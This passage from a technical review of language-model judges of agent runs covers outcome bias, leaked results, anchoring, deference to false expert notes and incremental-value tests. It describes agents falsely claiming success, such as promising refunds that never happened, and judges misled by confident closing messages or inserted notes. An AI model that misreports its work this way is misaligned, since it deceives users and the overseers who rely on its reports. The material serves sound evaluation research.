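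Length is a less reliable clue. Lù and Reddy note that failed web runs tend to be longer, because the agent tries more things before it gives up. In one of their examples, an untrained model searching for a customer's order took 10 actions and returned the wrong one, while the trained model found the right one in two. But on the requests bug, the 11-step run and the four-step run both passed. Showing the judge the first 60% of every run doesn't hide the length, because 60% of a long run is still longer than 60% of a short one. Showing the same number of steps from each run would hide it, but the judge would see very little of the long ones.

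A long run can also justify a lower score. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents that ran past 250 steps were typically stuck in a loop, which is a fault in the process whatever the result. A run's length can therefore leak the outcome and also be legitimate evidence about the process.

### Testing a redacted record for leaks

A developer can test a redaction by giving the redacted records to a language model and asking it to estimate the chance that each run succeeded. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model should be at least as capable as the judge, since a weaker one may miss clues that the judge could detect.

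It is tempting to treat any AUC above 0.5 as proof of a leak. But sound work succeeds more often than unsound work, so anyone who can recognize sound work can also predict success to some extent. In the earlier example, sound runs succeeded 70% of the time and unsound runs 40%, and the two were equally common. Sound runs then make up 64% of the successes and 33% of the failures. If the guesser recognizes sound work perfectly and knows nothing else about the result, its AUC is

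½ × (1 + 0.64 − 0.33) ≈ 0.65

If it classifies only 80% of runs correctly, as the judge in that example did, the AUC is about 0.59, so even a perfect redaction would produce an AUC above 0.5. An AUC of exactly 0.5 would be worrying, because it could mean the redaction had removed the evidence of quality along with the result.

An AUC of 0.85 would suggest that the guesser was using more than the soundness of the work. That need not mean there is a leak either, since the guesser can often tell which tasks are easier. The developer should therefore compare runs of the same task. Better still, people who don't know the results could first sort those runs by quality, and the developer could then test the guesser within each group. If the guesser can still tell successes from failures, the record probably contains some other clue to the result.

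The developer can find the clue by giving the guesser one feature at a time, such as the number of steps or the last action, and checking how well it guesses. The developer can also require the guesser to cite its evidence. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on predicting a coding agent's final reward before the run is over, includes a prompt that makes the judge give the exact evidence before it scores part of a run. If the guesser cites a leftover "all tests passed", the developer knows what to delete, although the evidence a model cites isn't always what determined its answer.

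A successful guess shows that the record contains information about the result, but not that the judge's scores depend on it. The image questions provide some evidence on this. Li and colleagues report an average process score of 0.97 on the easiest questions and 0.68 on the hardest. This gap would be expected if the judge inferred which answers were right, but also if hard questions led to worse reasoning. The second-hardest questions had an average answer score of 0.35, compared with 0.09 for the hardest, but the same process score of 0.68. A judge that mainly inferred correctness should have given the second-hardest group a higher process score. Since all 18 models answered every question, a more direct test would compare the process scores of right and wrong answers to the same question.

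## Tests of whether language models are swayed by known results

An experimenter can test whether a known result sways a judge by showing it the same work twice and changing only the information about the result. If the ratings differ by more than the judge's ordinary inconsistency, the added information caused the difference. Showing that the change is a mistake is harder, because a true report of failure can be fair evidence about the work. A judge that follows a false report has a separate fault, which is relying on the wrong source. An experiment can isolate the bias caused by a true result only if that result adds no evidence about the work.

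### The human benchmark

Baron and Hershey met that condition by telling people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Over seven such pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points.

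The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in 46%. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment without showing both versions to the same rater.

People were also poor judges of their own bias. Four of the students told Baron and Hershey that they had not considered outcomes, yet all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. In a later experiment, 29 people who said that outcomes should not count still favored successes by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30.

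The last experiment was designed so that outcome bias would favor the wrong answer. A student picks a deck of cards on behalf of a partner, and both win $20 if the card drawn is red. One deck is ordinary and the other has an unknown mix of colors. If the student tries the unknown deck and wins, switching to the ordinary one is a mistake. Assuming every mix was equally likely at first, the chance of another red card from the unknown deck is now two in three, compared with one in two for the ordinary deck. By the same reasoning, switching after a loss is correct. Yet people put more trust in the student who switched after a win. Of those who read that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. When the student had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

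Baron and Hershey distinguish outcome bias from hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. People with hindsight bias overestimate how likely an outcome looked before it happened. This can make a decision seem worse, because the decision maker seems to have ignored an obvious risk. Baron and Hershey's raters marked decisions down after bad outcomes even when they knew the exact risk. A judge of an AI agent could make both errors about the same failed run.

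### Hindsight in language models

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models for hindsight bias on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A comparable example would be a glass left at the edge of a table, which then falls. The models estimated the probability of each outcome under four conditions:

1. The model does not know what happened (foresight).
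2. It learns that the outcome occurred and has to reconstruct the prediction it would have made.
3. It does the same, with an instruction to set the outcome aside.
4. It learns that the outcome occurred and then answers the original question.

Hindsight bias would push the estimates in the second and third conditions above those in the first. The fourth condition checks for justified updating, because a model told that something happened should put its probability at 100%. Each estimate came from a separate call, so the model could not repeat an earlier answer from memory as Baron and Hershey's students did.

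With the instruction, estimates were slightly lower than foresight estimates in all four setups for which Jhang had preregistered a test: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings. For Flash, the average shift was −1.9 percentage points at the low setting and −4.0 at the high one. Jhang had tested for an upward shift and had set five points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

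Removing the instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 for Flash at the high setting. Flash's estimates were still about three points below its foresight estimates when it was not told to ignore anything. On average, Flash had no hindsight bias to correct, and the instruction moved its estimates further from foresight.

These results are some evidence against a large hindsight bias in recent models, at least for short, familiar situations. The situations come from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and Jhang notes that the wording of the reconstruction question may also have affected the answers. More importantly, the models estimated the probability of events and did not rate anyone's work. A model could estimate the odds correctly and still rate a plan lower because it failed, as the people in the roulette experiment did.

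### A false note from an expert

Researchers found early on that judges defer to other opinions. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of judge biases, includes authority bias (being swayed by authoritative references) and a bandwagon effect (being swayed by majority opinion). Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether judges are less vulnerable when they can check the facts themselves. Their judges had the agent's full trajectory and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files.

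The study used four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) and five sets of tasks, including SWE-bench Verified. Each judge first decided three times whether an agent had completed its task, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then judged the run three more times with an added note that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict. Automatic checkers supplied the correct answers.

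With the note, every judge reversed some of its correct verdicts on every set of tasks, up to 40% in the worst case. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. With a note claiming failure, it again confirmed all 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the run.

Some of the smaller effects might be noise. If a judge is right in 80% of its readings of a run, the majority of three readings will be wrong about 10% of the time even without a note. But noise of that size cannot explain a rate of 40%, and the judges' written reasoning also suggests deference. Brown and colleagues had another language model compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's work without the note. It classed 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as over-trust, meaning that the judge investigated,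 reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the expert. The smaller judges also invented supporting evidence or stopped looking too early.

The two Claude judges' verdicts changed more often in runs where the judges took more steps to investigate, possibly because difficult runs require more steps and also leave the judge less certain. The two open-weight judges' verdicts changed less often in runs where they took more steps.

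Brown and colleagues then varied the note given to Sonnet 4.6 and counted the types of error it reported in failed runs. Asserting an error in the note had far more effect than instructing the judge to check for it. The effect was also larger when the note was more confident, and when it was attributed to a domain expert rather than an earlier language-model judge. Naming a source without making a claim had about the same effect as meaningless text of the same length. A checker's verdict is a confident factual claim from an apparently reliable source, so it has the features that influenced the judge most.

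Moving the note from the judge's instructions or the end of the prompt to the middle of the trajectory, where it appeared as one of the agent's own messages, roughly halved its effect. This suggests that a developer who deletes the verdict but leaves the agent's claims of success in the record removes the stronger influence, though the claims may still sway the judge.

Following an expert isn't always a mistake, and nobody told the judges that the note was unreliable. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that a run succeeded, and an expert who is right 90% of the time reports a failure. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 4:9, or about 31%, so the judge should change its verdict. A judge that has counted the rows and is 99% sure should still be about 92% sure after the expert's report, and should keep its verdict. The over-trust cases are therefore better evidence of bias than the overall rate of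 reversals. The note was also sometimes right, because it always contradicted the judge's first verdict and that verdict was sometimes wrong.

### Random earlier scores

Judges may also see scores from earlier rounds of evaluation. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores act as anchors, numbers that pull later estimates toward them even when they are irrelevant. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts, which were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. One version of the prompt gave no history, another said that the text was a revision, and a third added an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text. The table compares the third version with the first, based on 100 calls per text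 at each of four settings for output randomness.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

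The drop in score is statistically significant for every model but the last, although for Llama 3.3 70B it is too small to matter. All eight are older models. Size doesn't explain the differences between them, since the smallest Llama's scores changed more than those of the two larger ones. The effect was weakest for code reviews, at −0.05 on average, compared with about −0.3 for the other types of text. Judges of coding agents might therefore be less affected, but this result is based on only five texts.

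The word "anchoring" may be slightly misleading. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at a few cases and found that adding the history changed the scores markedly, while changing the earlier score from one low value to another made relatively little difference. The scores may have changed mainly because the history showed that someone had already rejected the text. The attempt number may also have contributed, since it appeared only alongside the score.

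As with the expert's note, a judge that believes the earlier score is a genuine evaluation has some reason to use it. But a developer who asks for a second evaluation usually wants an independent one, which these judges did not provide. An early mistake can also persist through later rounds of review. In a separate test on human-labeled company data, a history containing a wrong label shifted 10% of correct judgments toward that label and blocked 48% of the corrections the judge would otherwise have made.

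False notes and random scores can reveal misplaced trust, but they don't show how a true result affects a process score. To test that, an experimenter would need true results decided by chance, as with Baron and Hershey's roulette wheel. The experimenter could use runs in which a random server failure, after the agent's last step, determined whether the task succeeded. The result would give no information about the agent's work, so any effect on the process score would be outcome bias.

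### Opposite effects that cancel

Even a well-designed test can miss a bias if its researchers look only at the average change. In an invented example, a judge scores the process in four runs from 1 to 5, first with the verdict hidden and then knowing that all four passed.

| Run | Verdict hidden | Told "passed" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no tests | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Short, one test | 3 | 4 | +1 |
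| Long, several tests | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Long, several tests and a review | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **3.5** | **0** |

Here, the judge credits the short runs for passing and treats the extra checks in the long runs as wasted effort. The most careful run drops from a clear first place to a tie with a run that contained a single test. The average doesn't change, so a researcher who looked only at that might conclude that the verdict has no effect. An agent trained on the second set of scores would be rewarded much less for checking its work.

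The average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, is one full point. That figure is a better guide, but it includes any variation in the judge's scores that would occur anyway. To measure that variation, the researcher should also have the judge score each run twice with the verdict hidden. It also helps to decide in advance which kinds of run to compare, such as tested and untested ones, and to report the change for each.

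The experiments above differ in how exposed they are to this problem. Brown and colleagues counted overturned verdicts, so a reversal from pass to fail can't offset one from fail to pass. They also reported the two directions separately. False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks, and less on SWE-bench Verified. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only low earlier scores, so no high ones could pull the average back up.

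Opposite shifts are more likely to cancel out in Jhang's hindsight figures, because these average the shifts for both outcomes of all 90 situations. An average of −2 points could hide larger shifts in both directions. Averaging over models can hide opposite changes just as well. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, GPT-OSS-120B's error in the fourth condition, where the right answer was 100%, rose by 10.7 points, while Sonnet's fell by 4.2 points.

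### Telling the judge to ignore the result

Most of the evidence suggests that telling a judge to ignore a result does not stop the result from influencing it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning to disregard the history and, separately, step-by-step reasoning before scoring. Neither reduced the effect on the one combination of model and task where they tested both, though the warning somewhat improved accuracy on the company data. Both they and Jhang cite Lou and Sun, who found that anchoring in numerical estimates persisted despite similar instructions. Brown and colleagues report that simple countermeasures reduced but did not eliminate the harm from false notes, and also removed some of the corrections that true notes had produced.

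Jhang's instruction lowered the estimates of two models but did not bring them back to what the models had estimated without knowing the result. Lower scores alone do not show that an instruction works, since a judge may overcorrect. A developer can test an instruction by having the judge score the same runs with the result hidden, with the result shown, and with the result shown alongside the instruction. If the instruction works, the scores given with it should match the hidden-result scores on each run, allowing for the judge's usual inconsistency.

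## The same judge with and without the result

Yan and colleagues had one judge score the same agent runs under four conditions that differed only in the evidence it received. They compared the scores with another result that neither the agent nor the judge could have seen. This comparison shows whether a true verdict makes a judge's scores more accurate, which experiments with random earlier scores can't show.

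### A hidden check on every test

The agents were three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each of the 158 tasks was to write a test that exposes a known bug in one of seven Python projects from SWE-bench Verified. An agent could take up to 14 actions and never saw the fix. The agents made eight attempts at each task, and nine attempts were discarded for technical reasons, leaving 1,255 runs.

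A test can fail on the buggy code because it exposes the bug or because the agent misspelled a function name, so the checker's verdict on that code can be misleading. Yan and colleagues therefore ran the tests again using material hidden from both the agent and the judge. A test had to pass once the real fix was in place, give the same result when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change to the project. Only 208 runs (16.6%) produced a test that met these conditions.

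| Verdict on the buggy code | Runs | Met the hidden endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Test ran and failed | 722 | 208 |
| Test ran and passed | 186 | 0 |
| Test did not run | 232 | 0 |
| No test submitted | 115 | 0 |

A test that doesn't fail on the buggy code can't expose the bug, so only the tests from the 722 runs in the first row could have exposed it. Most of those tests failed for a reason the fix did not address.

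The endpoint is still a result, although a better one than the verdict. It measures whether the test is good, and an agent can write a good test after a disorderly search. The study therefore measures how well a process score predicts the quality of the product, which is only indirect evidence of whether the process was sound.

### What a score adds to the verdict

A developer who considers paying for a judge already has the verdict and the cost of each run. The incremental value of the judge's score is the improvement in prediction beyond those two:

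Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)

E is the hidden endpoint, T the verdict, C the resource use (tokens, time and number of turns) and S the masked judge's score. m measures how well a statistical model predicts E from the variables to the right of the bar. Yan and colleagues mainly use the AUC, comparing runs that met the endpoint with runs that did not. A score that only repeats the verdict has an incremental value of zero, even if it predicts the endpoint well by itself.

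The statistical model is a logistic regression. To predict the runs in one project, it uses only data from the other projects, so it can't learn that agents tend to do well in that project. The judge is Qwen3 32B, and its score is the average of its five ratings.

| Already known | AUC without the score | AUC with the score | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.668 | 0.820 | +0.152 (0.094 to 0.208) |
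| Verdict and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 | +0.050 (0.020 to 0.081) |
| Verdict, cost and eight counts | 0.827 | 0.847 | +0.020 (0.002 to 0.038) |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a figure would vary in a new sample. The program repeatedly draws 158 tasks at random from the original 158, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of these gains. The program draws whole tasks because the eight attempts at a task are not independent of each other. A stricter version also refits the regression on every draw. In that version, the gain over verdict and cost has an interval of 0.013 to 0.095, which still excludes zero, but the gain in the last row has an interval of −0.001 to 0.048, which includes zero.

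The eight counts record simple facts about a run, such as how many files the agent read, how often it ran a test and how long the submitted test was. Yan and colleagues conclude that most of what the judge adds can be recovered from these counts, so developers should log them. The counts are easy to collect and worth logging, but the results are weak evidence that they can replace a judge. If the counts contained the judge's information, adding them to verdict and cost should have raised the AUC from 0.826 most of the way to 0.876, but it rose only to 0.827. The gain from adding the judge's score shrank because the AUC with the score fell from 0.876 to 0.847 when the counts were included. A regression with eight more inputs probably learned patterns that did not carry over to new projects.

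### Four sets of evidence

The masked judge read the bug report, every action with its result, and the submitted test. In the other conditions, Yan and colleagues added the real fix, added the verdict in words, or replaced every tool output with a placeholder.

| Evidence for the 32B judge | AUC of the score alone | Change from masked (95% interval) | Gain over verdict and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
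| The run (masked) | 0.728 | – | +0.050 |
| The run and the reference fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to 0.043) | +0.052 |
| The run and the verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (0.061 to 0.149) | +0.056 |
| The run without tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to 0.050) | +0.036 |

Only the verdict made a clear difference. It also helped a 14B judge that reasoned before scoring, raising its AUC by 0.071. Yan and colleagues had expected the reference fix to be the most serious leak, since a judge could check the test against it, but the 32B judge gained little from seeing it.

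They also say that removing tool outputs does not make the judge worse, which is too strong because the interval allows a loss of 0.07. The 14B judge without reasoning did 0.047 worse when the outputs were removed, on the 1,151 runs that both judges scored in both conditions.

A careful reader could have predicted the verdict in many runs from the results of the agents' own draft tests. The 32B judge evidently did not make full use of those results. If it had, seeing the verdict would have added little, and removing the outputs would have hurt its performance more. The gap between 0.728 and 0.831 may therefore be partly due to poor reading, and if so, a stronger judge would narrow it without seeing the verdict.

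### Is the gain inflation?

Yan and colleagues write that disclosing the verdict "inflates" the judge's discrimination. The word suggests that the extra accuracy is false, but the verdict is a real clue to the endpoint. To see how good a clue, pick one of the 208 good runs and one of the other 1,047 at random. For 533 of those 1,047, the verdict differs from that of the good run and ranks the pair correctly. For the other 514, the verdicts are the same, which counts as half:

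(533 + 514/2) / 1,047 ≈ 0.755

Someone who never read the run and only repeated the verdict would beat the masked judge's 0.728. (The regression credits the verdict with just 0.668, probably because the share of good tests varies so much between projects that predictions from one set of projects rank the others badly. The gain of 0.152 over the verdict alone is therefore likely to be too high.)

The better objection to disclosure is that the developer already has this information. A developer could place the 722 runs whose test ran and failed above all the others, then use the masked score to order the runs within that group. In the group, 42.0% of runs with a masked score above the median met the endpoint, compared with 17.2% of the rest. Those two percentages imply an AUC of about 0.65 within the group. The AUC for all the runs is then

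533/1,047 × 1 + 514/1,047 × 0.65 ≈ 0.83

This matches the informed judge's 0.831, so telling the judge the verdict achieved about as much as adding a line of code that sorts by the verdict first.

A regression check by Yan and colleagues is consistent with this. Once the baseline contained the verdict, the masked score and their interaction, the informed score's further contribution had an interval of −0.005 to 0.027. But this result also weakens one of their arguments, that the informed score's gain of 0.056 over verdict and cost is a sign of contamination because "genuine information cannot appear twice". The informed judge had also read the run, and reading it gave the masked judge a gain of 0.050, so most of the 0.056 could come from the same information.

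"Inflation" is a fair complaint when a developer publishes 0.831 as a measure of how well a judge understands agents' work, because doing so credits the judge with the checker's work. But the informed score better predicts whether the test is good.

None of this shows outcome bias. A biased judge would assess the work less accurately after seeing the verdict, and the 722 runs in the first group offer a way to check for this. The judge received the same verdict for all of them, so the verdict can't help to rank them against each other, and a lower AUC within the group than the masked judge's would mean that the verdict had made the judge's assessment worse. To reach 0.831 overall, the informed judge must have had an AUC of at least 0.66 within the group, even if it ranked all 722 runs above every other run. The masked judge's AUC within the group is roughly 0.65, so there is no sign of a large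 distortion. But "the test ran and failed" is a fairly neutral fact in this task, where the agent is meant to produce a failing test, and a judge might react more strongly to "the agent failed".

### Results and the ranking of steps

Two studies of scores for single steps suggest that information about the rest of a run can help without dominating the scores. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tests a model that is given the outcome of an episode and then assigns each step a probability. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the kind of step explained 39% of the variance in scores, while the outcome explained 7%. An action that had no effect received the same low score whether the episode was won or lost.

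The 7% understates the outcome's influence on the scores of whole runs, because most of the variance is between steps within a single episode. Almost no lost episode had a higher average score than the median won episode. That is reassuring if the scores are meant to stop an agent from earning credit for failure, but it would be a problem for a developer who wanted to recognize good work that failed through bad luck.

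*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compares a judge given only the steps up to the one it is scoring with the same judge given the full trajectory. Adding the later steps moved an action by an average of 3.30 places in the judge's ranking. In one example, an agent had to heat a mug before putting it away. Without the later steps, the judge scored putting the mug down too early at 0.79, going to the microwave at 0.23, and opening it at 0.20. The scores for the microwave steps rose as the judge was given more of what followed.

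The judge's early scores were wrong in this case, and hiding what came later would have left them wrong. But the full trajectory includes the later work as well as the ending, so the improvement can't be attributed to the result. A change in ranking is also not always an improvement, though it was in the mug example.

### Judges of different sizes

Yan and colleagues gave the masked runs to other judges as well. The gains below are over verdict and cost.

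| Masked judge | AUC of the score alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.642 | +0.014 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.676 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.665 | +0.023 |
| Qwen3 14B with reasoning | 0.700 | +0.018 |
| Qwen3 30B, 3B active | 0.671 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.728 | +0.050 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.610 | +0.002 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.556 | +0.003 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.717 | +0.049 |

For the four Qwen judges from 4B to 14B, no gain over the verdict and cost is distinguishable from zero. The intervals are wide, reaching 0.065 for the plain 14B judge, so small judges may add something. But the 32B judge's gain was larger than each of theirs by 0.027 to 0.036, and the intervals for all four differences exclude zero. Reasoning before scoring improved the 14B judge's AUC but did not increase its gain.

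Yan and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma models and found a similar jump between 12B and 27B. The 30B Qwen model, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, performed like a small one. Random variation in the judge's output does not explain the differences. Scoring the runs three times with some randomness left the 32B judge's gain at 0.050. Averaging three scores from the 14B judge gave a gain of only 0.021, about the same as with a single score.

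The agent's ability mattered even more than the judge's. The 32B judge added 0.110 for runs by the 4B agent, but only 0.020 for the 8B agent and 0.012 for the 14B agent, and the last two gains are compatible with zero. Verdict and cost predicted the endpoint poorly for the 4B agent, with an AUC of 0.652, and well for the 8B and 14B agents, at 0.862 and 0.836. A masked judge helps most where the visible result is least predictive, and much of the average gain of 0.050 comes from the 4B agent.

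### What the judge was grading

The five ratings in the process score were not equally useful. Specificity alone had an AUC of 0.753, better than the average of all five. Recovery, the only rating not tied to the definition of the endpoint, had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing. This suggests that the judge based its "process score" mostly on the submitted test. However, the recovery ratings averaged 1.26 out of 5, so nearly all were at the bottom of the scale and could hardly have predicted anything.

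Published scoring schemes that Yan and colleagues ran on the same data show the same split. On this task, the schemes closest to a pure process score were the least informative about whether the work was good. The rubrics from MCP-Bench and Agent-as-a-Judge, which consider what the submitted work does, added 0.053 and 0.034 over verdict and cost. TRACE, which combines efficiency, adaptivity and freedom from invented facts, had a gain of −0.006.

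The judge also gave each run an overall score out of 100. That score had an AUC of 0.705, lower than the 0.728 from averaging the five ratings the judge had just written. This is a reason for developers to store the separate ratings instead of asking only for a total.

### Sorting runs and choosing between attempts

The masked score helped identify which runs to trust. If a developer rejects half of the runs, a filter based on verdict and cost keeps 93.3% of the good tests, and adding the score raises this to 97.1%. Scores from only the first four actions of a run improved the AUC by 0.061 over the corresponding baseline. No verdict exists at that stage, so these scores can't simply repeat one. A developer could also use them to flag a run before it finishes.

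The score was much less useful for picking the best of several attempts at one task, where it improved the success rate by 0.006 across 473 groups. Using it to decide on a single retry gained almost nothing. Both results matter for training because many reinforcement learning methods reward an attempt by comparing it with others at the same task.

A smaller comparison by Yan and colleagues is more encouraging. In 46 pairs of runs, the same agent attempted the same task and received the same verdict, but only one run met the endpoint. The judge scored that run higher in 26 pairs, lower in nine and the same in 11. The judge can therefore tell attempts apart to some degree, but such pairs are rare. When every attempt in a group fails, even a perfect judge cannot pick a successful one.

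Those pairs also address the study's main weakness, the uneven distribution of good tests across projects. Two projects, sympy and xarray, produced 91% of the 208 good tests. Sphinx produced only one in 295 runs, and it accounts for 28% of the runs that missed the endpoint. A judge could therefore get a higher AUC by giving sphinx runs lower scores, without reading any of them well. The pairs rule this out because both runs in a pair concern the same bug, but there are only 35 decided pairs.

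All the agents and judges in the main study were also quantized (compressed to use less memory), and the agents had no more than 14 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues chose to average the five ratings after looking at a pilot of 316 runs. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since the gain was 0.031 in the pilot and 0.061 in the later runs. But the later runs included all those by the weakest agent, so the larger figure is not a clean replication.

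### Deleting the closing message

The agent's closing message is a less reliable report of the outcome than the verdict. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Of 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani used text patterns to class 616 of the failures as false successes and 753 as honest failures, in which the agent admits that it can't help or hands the customer to a person. The rest were ambiguous.

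Five judges then read a sample of about 95 false successes and 105 real ones, without seeing the database check. Advani showed them the full conversation in one condition and deleted only the agent's final message in another. The AUC is the chance that a judge rates a false success as more likely to have failed than a real one.

| Judge | With closing message | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
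| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | +0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | +0.064 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | +0.004 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | −0.022 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | +0.076 |

Deleting the message raised the AUC of four of the five judges, and the average gain across all five was 0.03. With a sample of this size, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the individual changes could easily be chance. Every judge still performed badly after the deletion. Removing everything the agent had written, so that only the customer's requests and the tool calls and outputs remained, helped GPT-4o, Sonnet and o3-mini but made the other two worse.

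A separate test gives better evidence that the closing message itself can mislead a judge, though in most cases it didn't. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success and left the rest of each run unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

Advani attributes the judges' failure to reliance on confident closing language, because they consistently rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes. But that ranking is reasonable, since an agent that gives up is more obviously unsuccessful. The pattern also held in every condition, including those without the closing message, so the judges must have been responding to something else as well. In a second set of tasks, judges saw only the sequence of commands that coding agents had sent to simulated apps, and still scored no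 higher than 0.54. That comparison was also between false successes and honest failures, so a judge that correctly failed every run would have scored 0.5.

The judges may also have lacked information. Sonnet scored 0.576 with the full conversation and 0.632 when also given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so the specification seems to have helped. Advani instead compares the 0.632 with the 0.640 from deleting the closing message, and concludes that judges fail to use the information they have.

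Advani instead recommends a simple word-frequency classifier, which reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It had the advantage of training on labeled runs from the same benchmark, and its AUC fell to about 0.7 or below when it was moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining. The claim that it catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge doesn't hold up, because the published precision and recall imply that the two were scored on samples with different rates of false successes, about 7% for the classifier and about 45% for the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them, even if every flag is correct.

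### Newer judges

The judges in the false-success study date from 2025 or earlier. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) ran a larger test of the agent's final message with GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These judges read a bug report and an agent's edit, then decided whether the edit fixed the bug. Li compared their verdicts with the message, without it, and with a placebo, for 21 agents and 100 SWE-bench tasks. The prediction was that the message would make judges accept more failed edits, but none of the three showed any sign of this (adjusted p-values of 1.0).

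Recent judges may be harder to fool with a confident message, but the two experiments also differ in what else the judge could inspect. A judge can check an edit against the bug report, while a customer-service judge has to work out whether a refund went through. Li's judges still made many mistakes without any message to mislead them. In the main part of the study, which covered 35 agents, GPT-6 Sol typically accepted 40% of failed edits, and the other two judges about 66%. On the same tasks, the judges accepted more failed edits from agents with higher success rates. A masked judge may therefore become less reliable as agents improve, because the agents' mistakes look more like correct work.

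No one appears to have tested incremental value with a frontier judge yet. The closest evidence comes from *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Claude Opus 4.7 scored their trajectories without the answer key, giving an average of 0.922 to runs that reached the correct answer and 0.456 to the others. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the reported spreads imply an AUC of about 0.99, far above the 0.728 of the 32B judge of coding runs.

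The coding judge's figure measures how well it predicted a hidden property of the agent's work, while Opus 4.7's figure comes from a comparison with the correctness of the final answer, which a strong model can often work out for itself. The benchmark's developers already have the answer key, so a score that only tracks correctness adds no value for them. When they removed a specific piece of evidence from the trajectories in a further test, the score fell by 0.41, and in 73% of cases the judge marked down exactly the milestone that had lost its evidence. This result better supports the claim that the judge was assessing the work.

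## Judges that read only the final reply

A judge that reads only the final reply is faster than one that reads the whole run, but it misses any fault that doesn't show in the reply. In Mohammadi's customer-service test, a judge took 3.5 seconds to assess a request and reply, and 10.4 seconds to check every step. To find out how much the missed faults matter, researchers have planted faults in correct runs and audited runs that a benchmark counted as successes.

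### One planted fault per run

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk for refunds, with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the customer is eligible. It then either refunds the authorized amount or escalates the case to a person. Finally, it replies to the customer, claiming only what the tools have shown. The refund tool doesn't enforce this procedure, so an agent can skip the eligibility check and still refund the right amount.

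A fixed script, not a language model, produces the clean runs. It follows the procedure in six steps, and a program confirms that each run breaks no rule. To plant a fault, another program changes one step and replays the calls, so every tool output in the faulty run is genuine. Mohammadi therefore knows which runs are faulty, where the fault is, and what the same run looks like without it. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

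Two of the judges use the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, with the same procedure and list of fault types. The first reads only the request and the reply. The second also reads every step and has instructions to check the steps in order.

| Planted fault | Reply changes | Refund or escalation still correct | Flagged by reply-only judge | Flagged by step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | no | yes | 34% | 100% |
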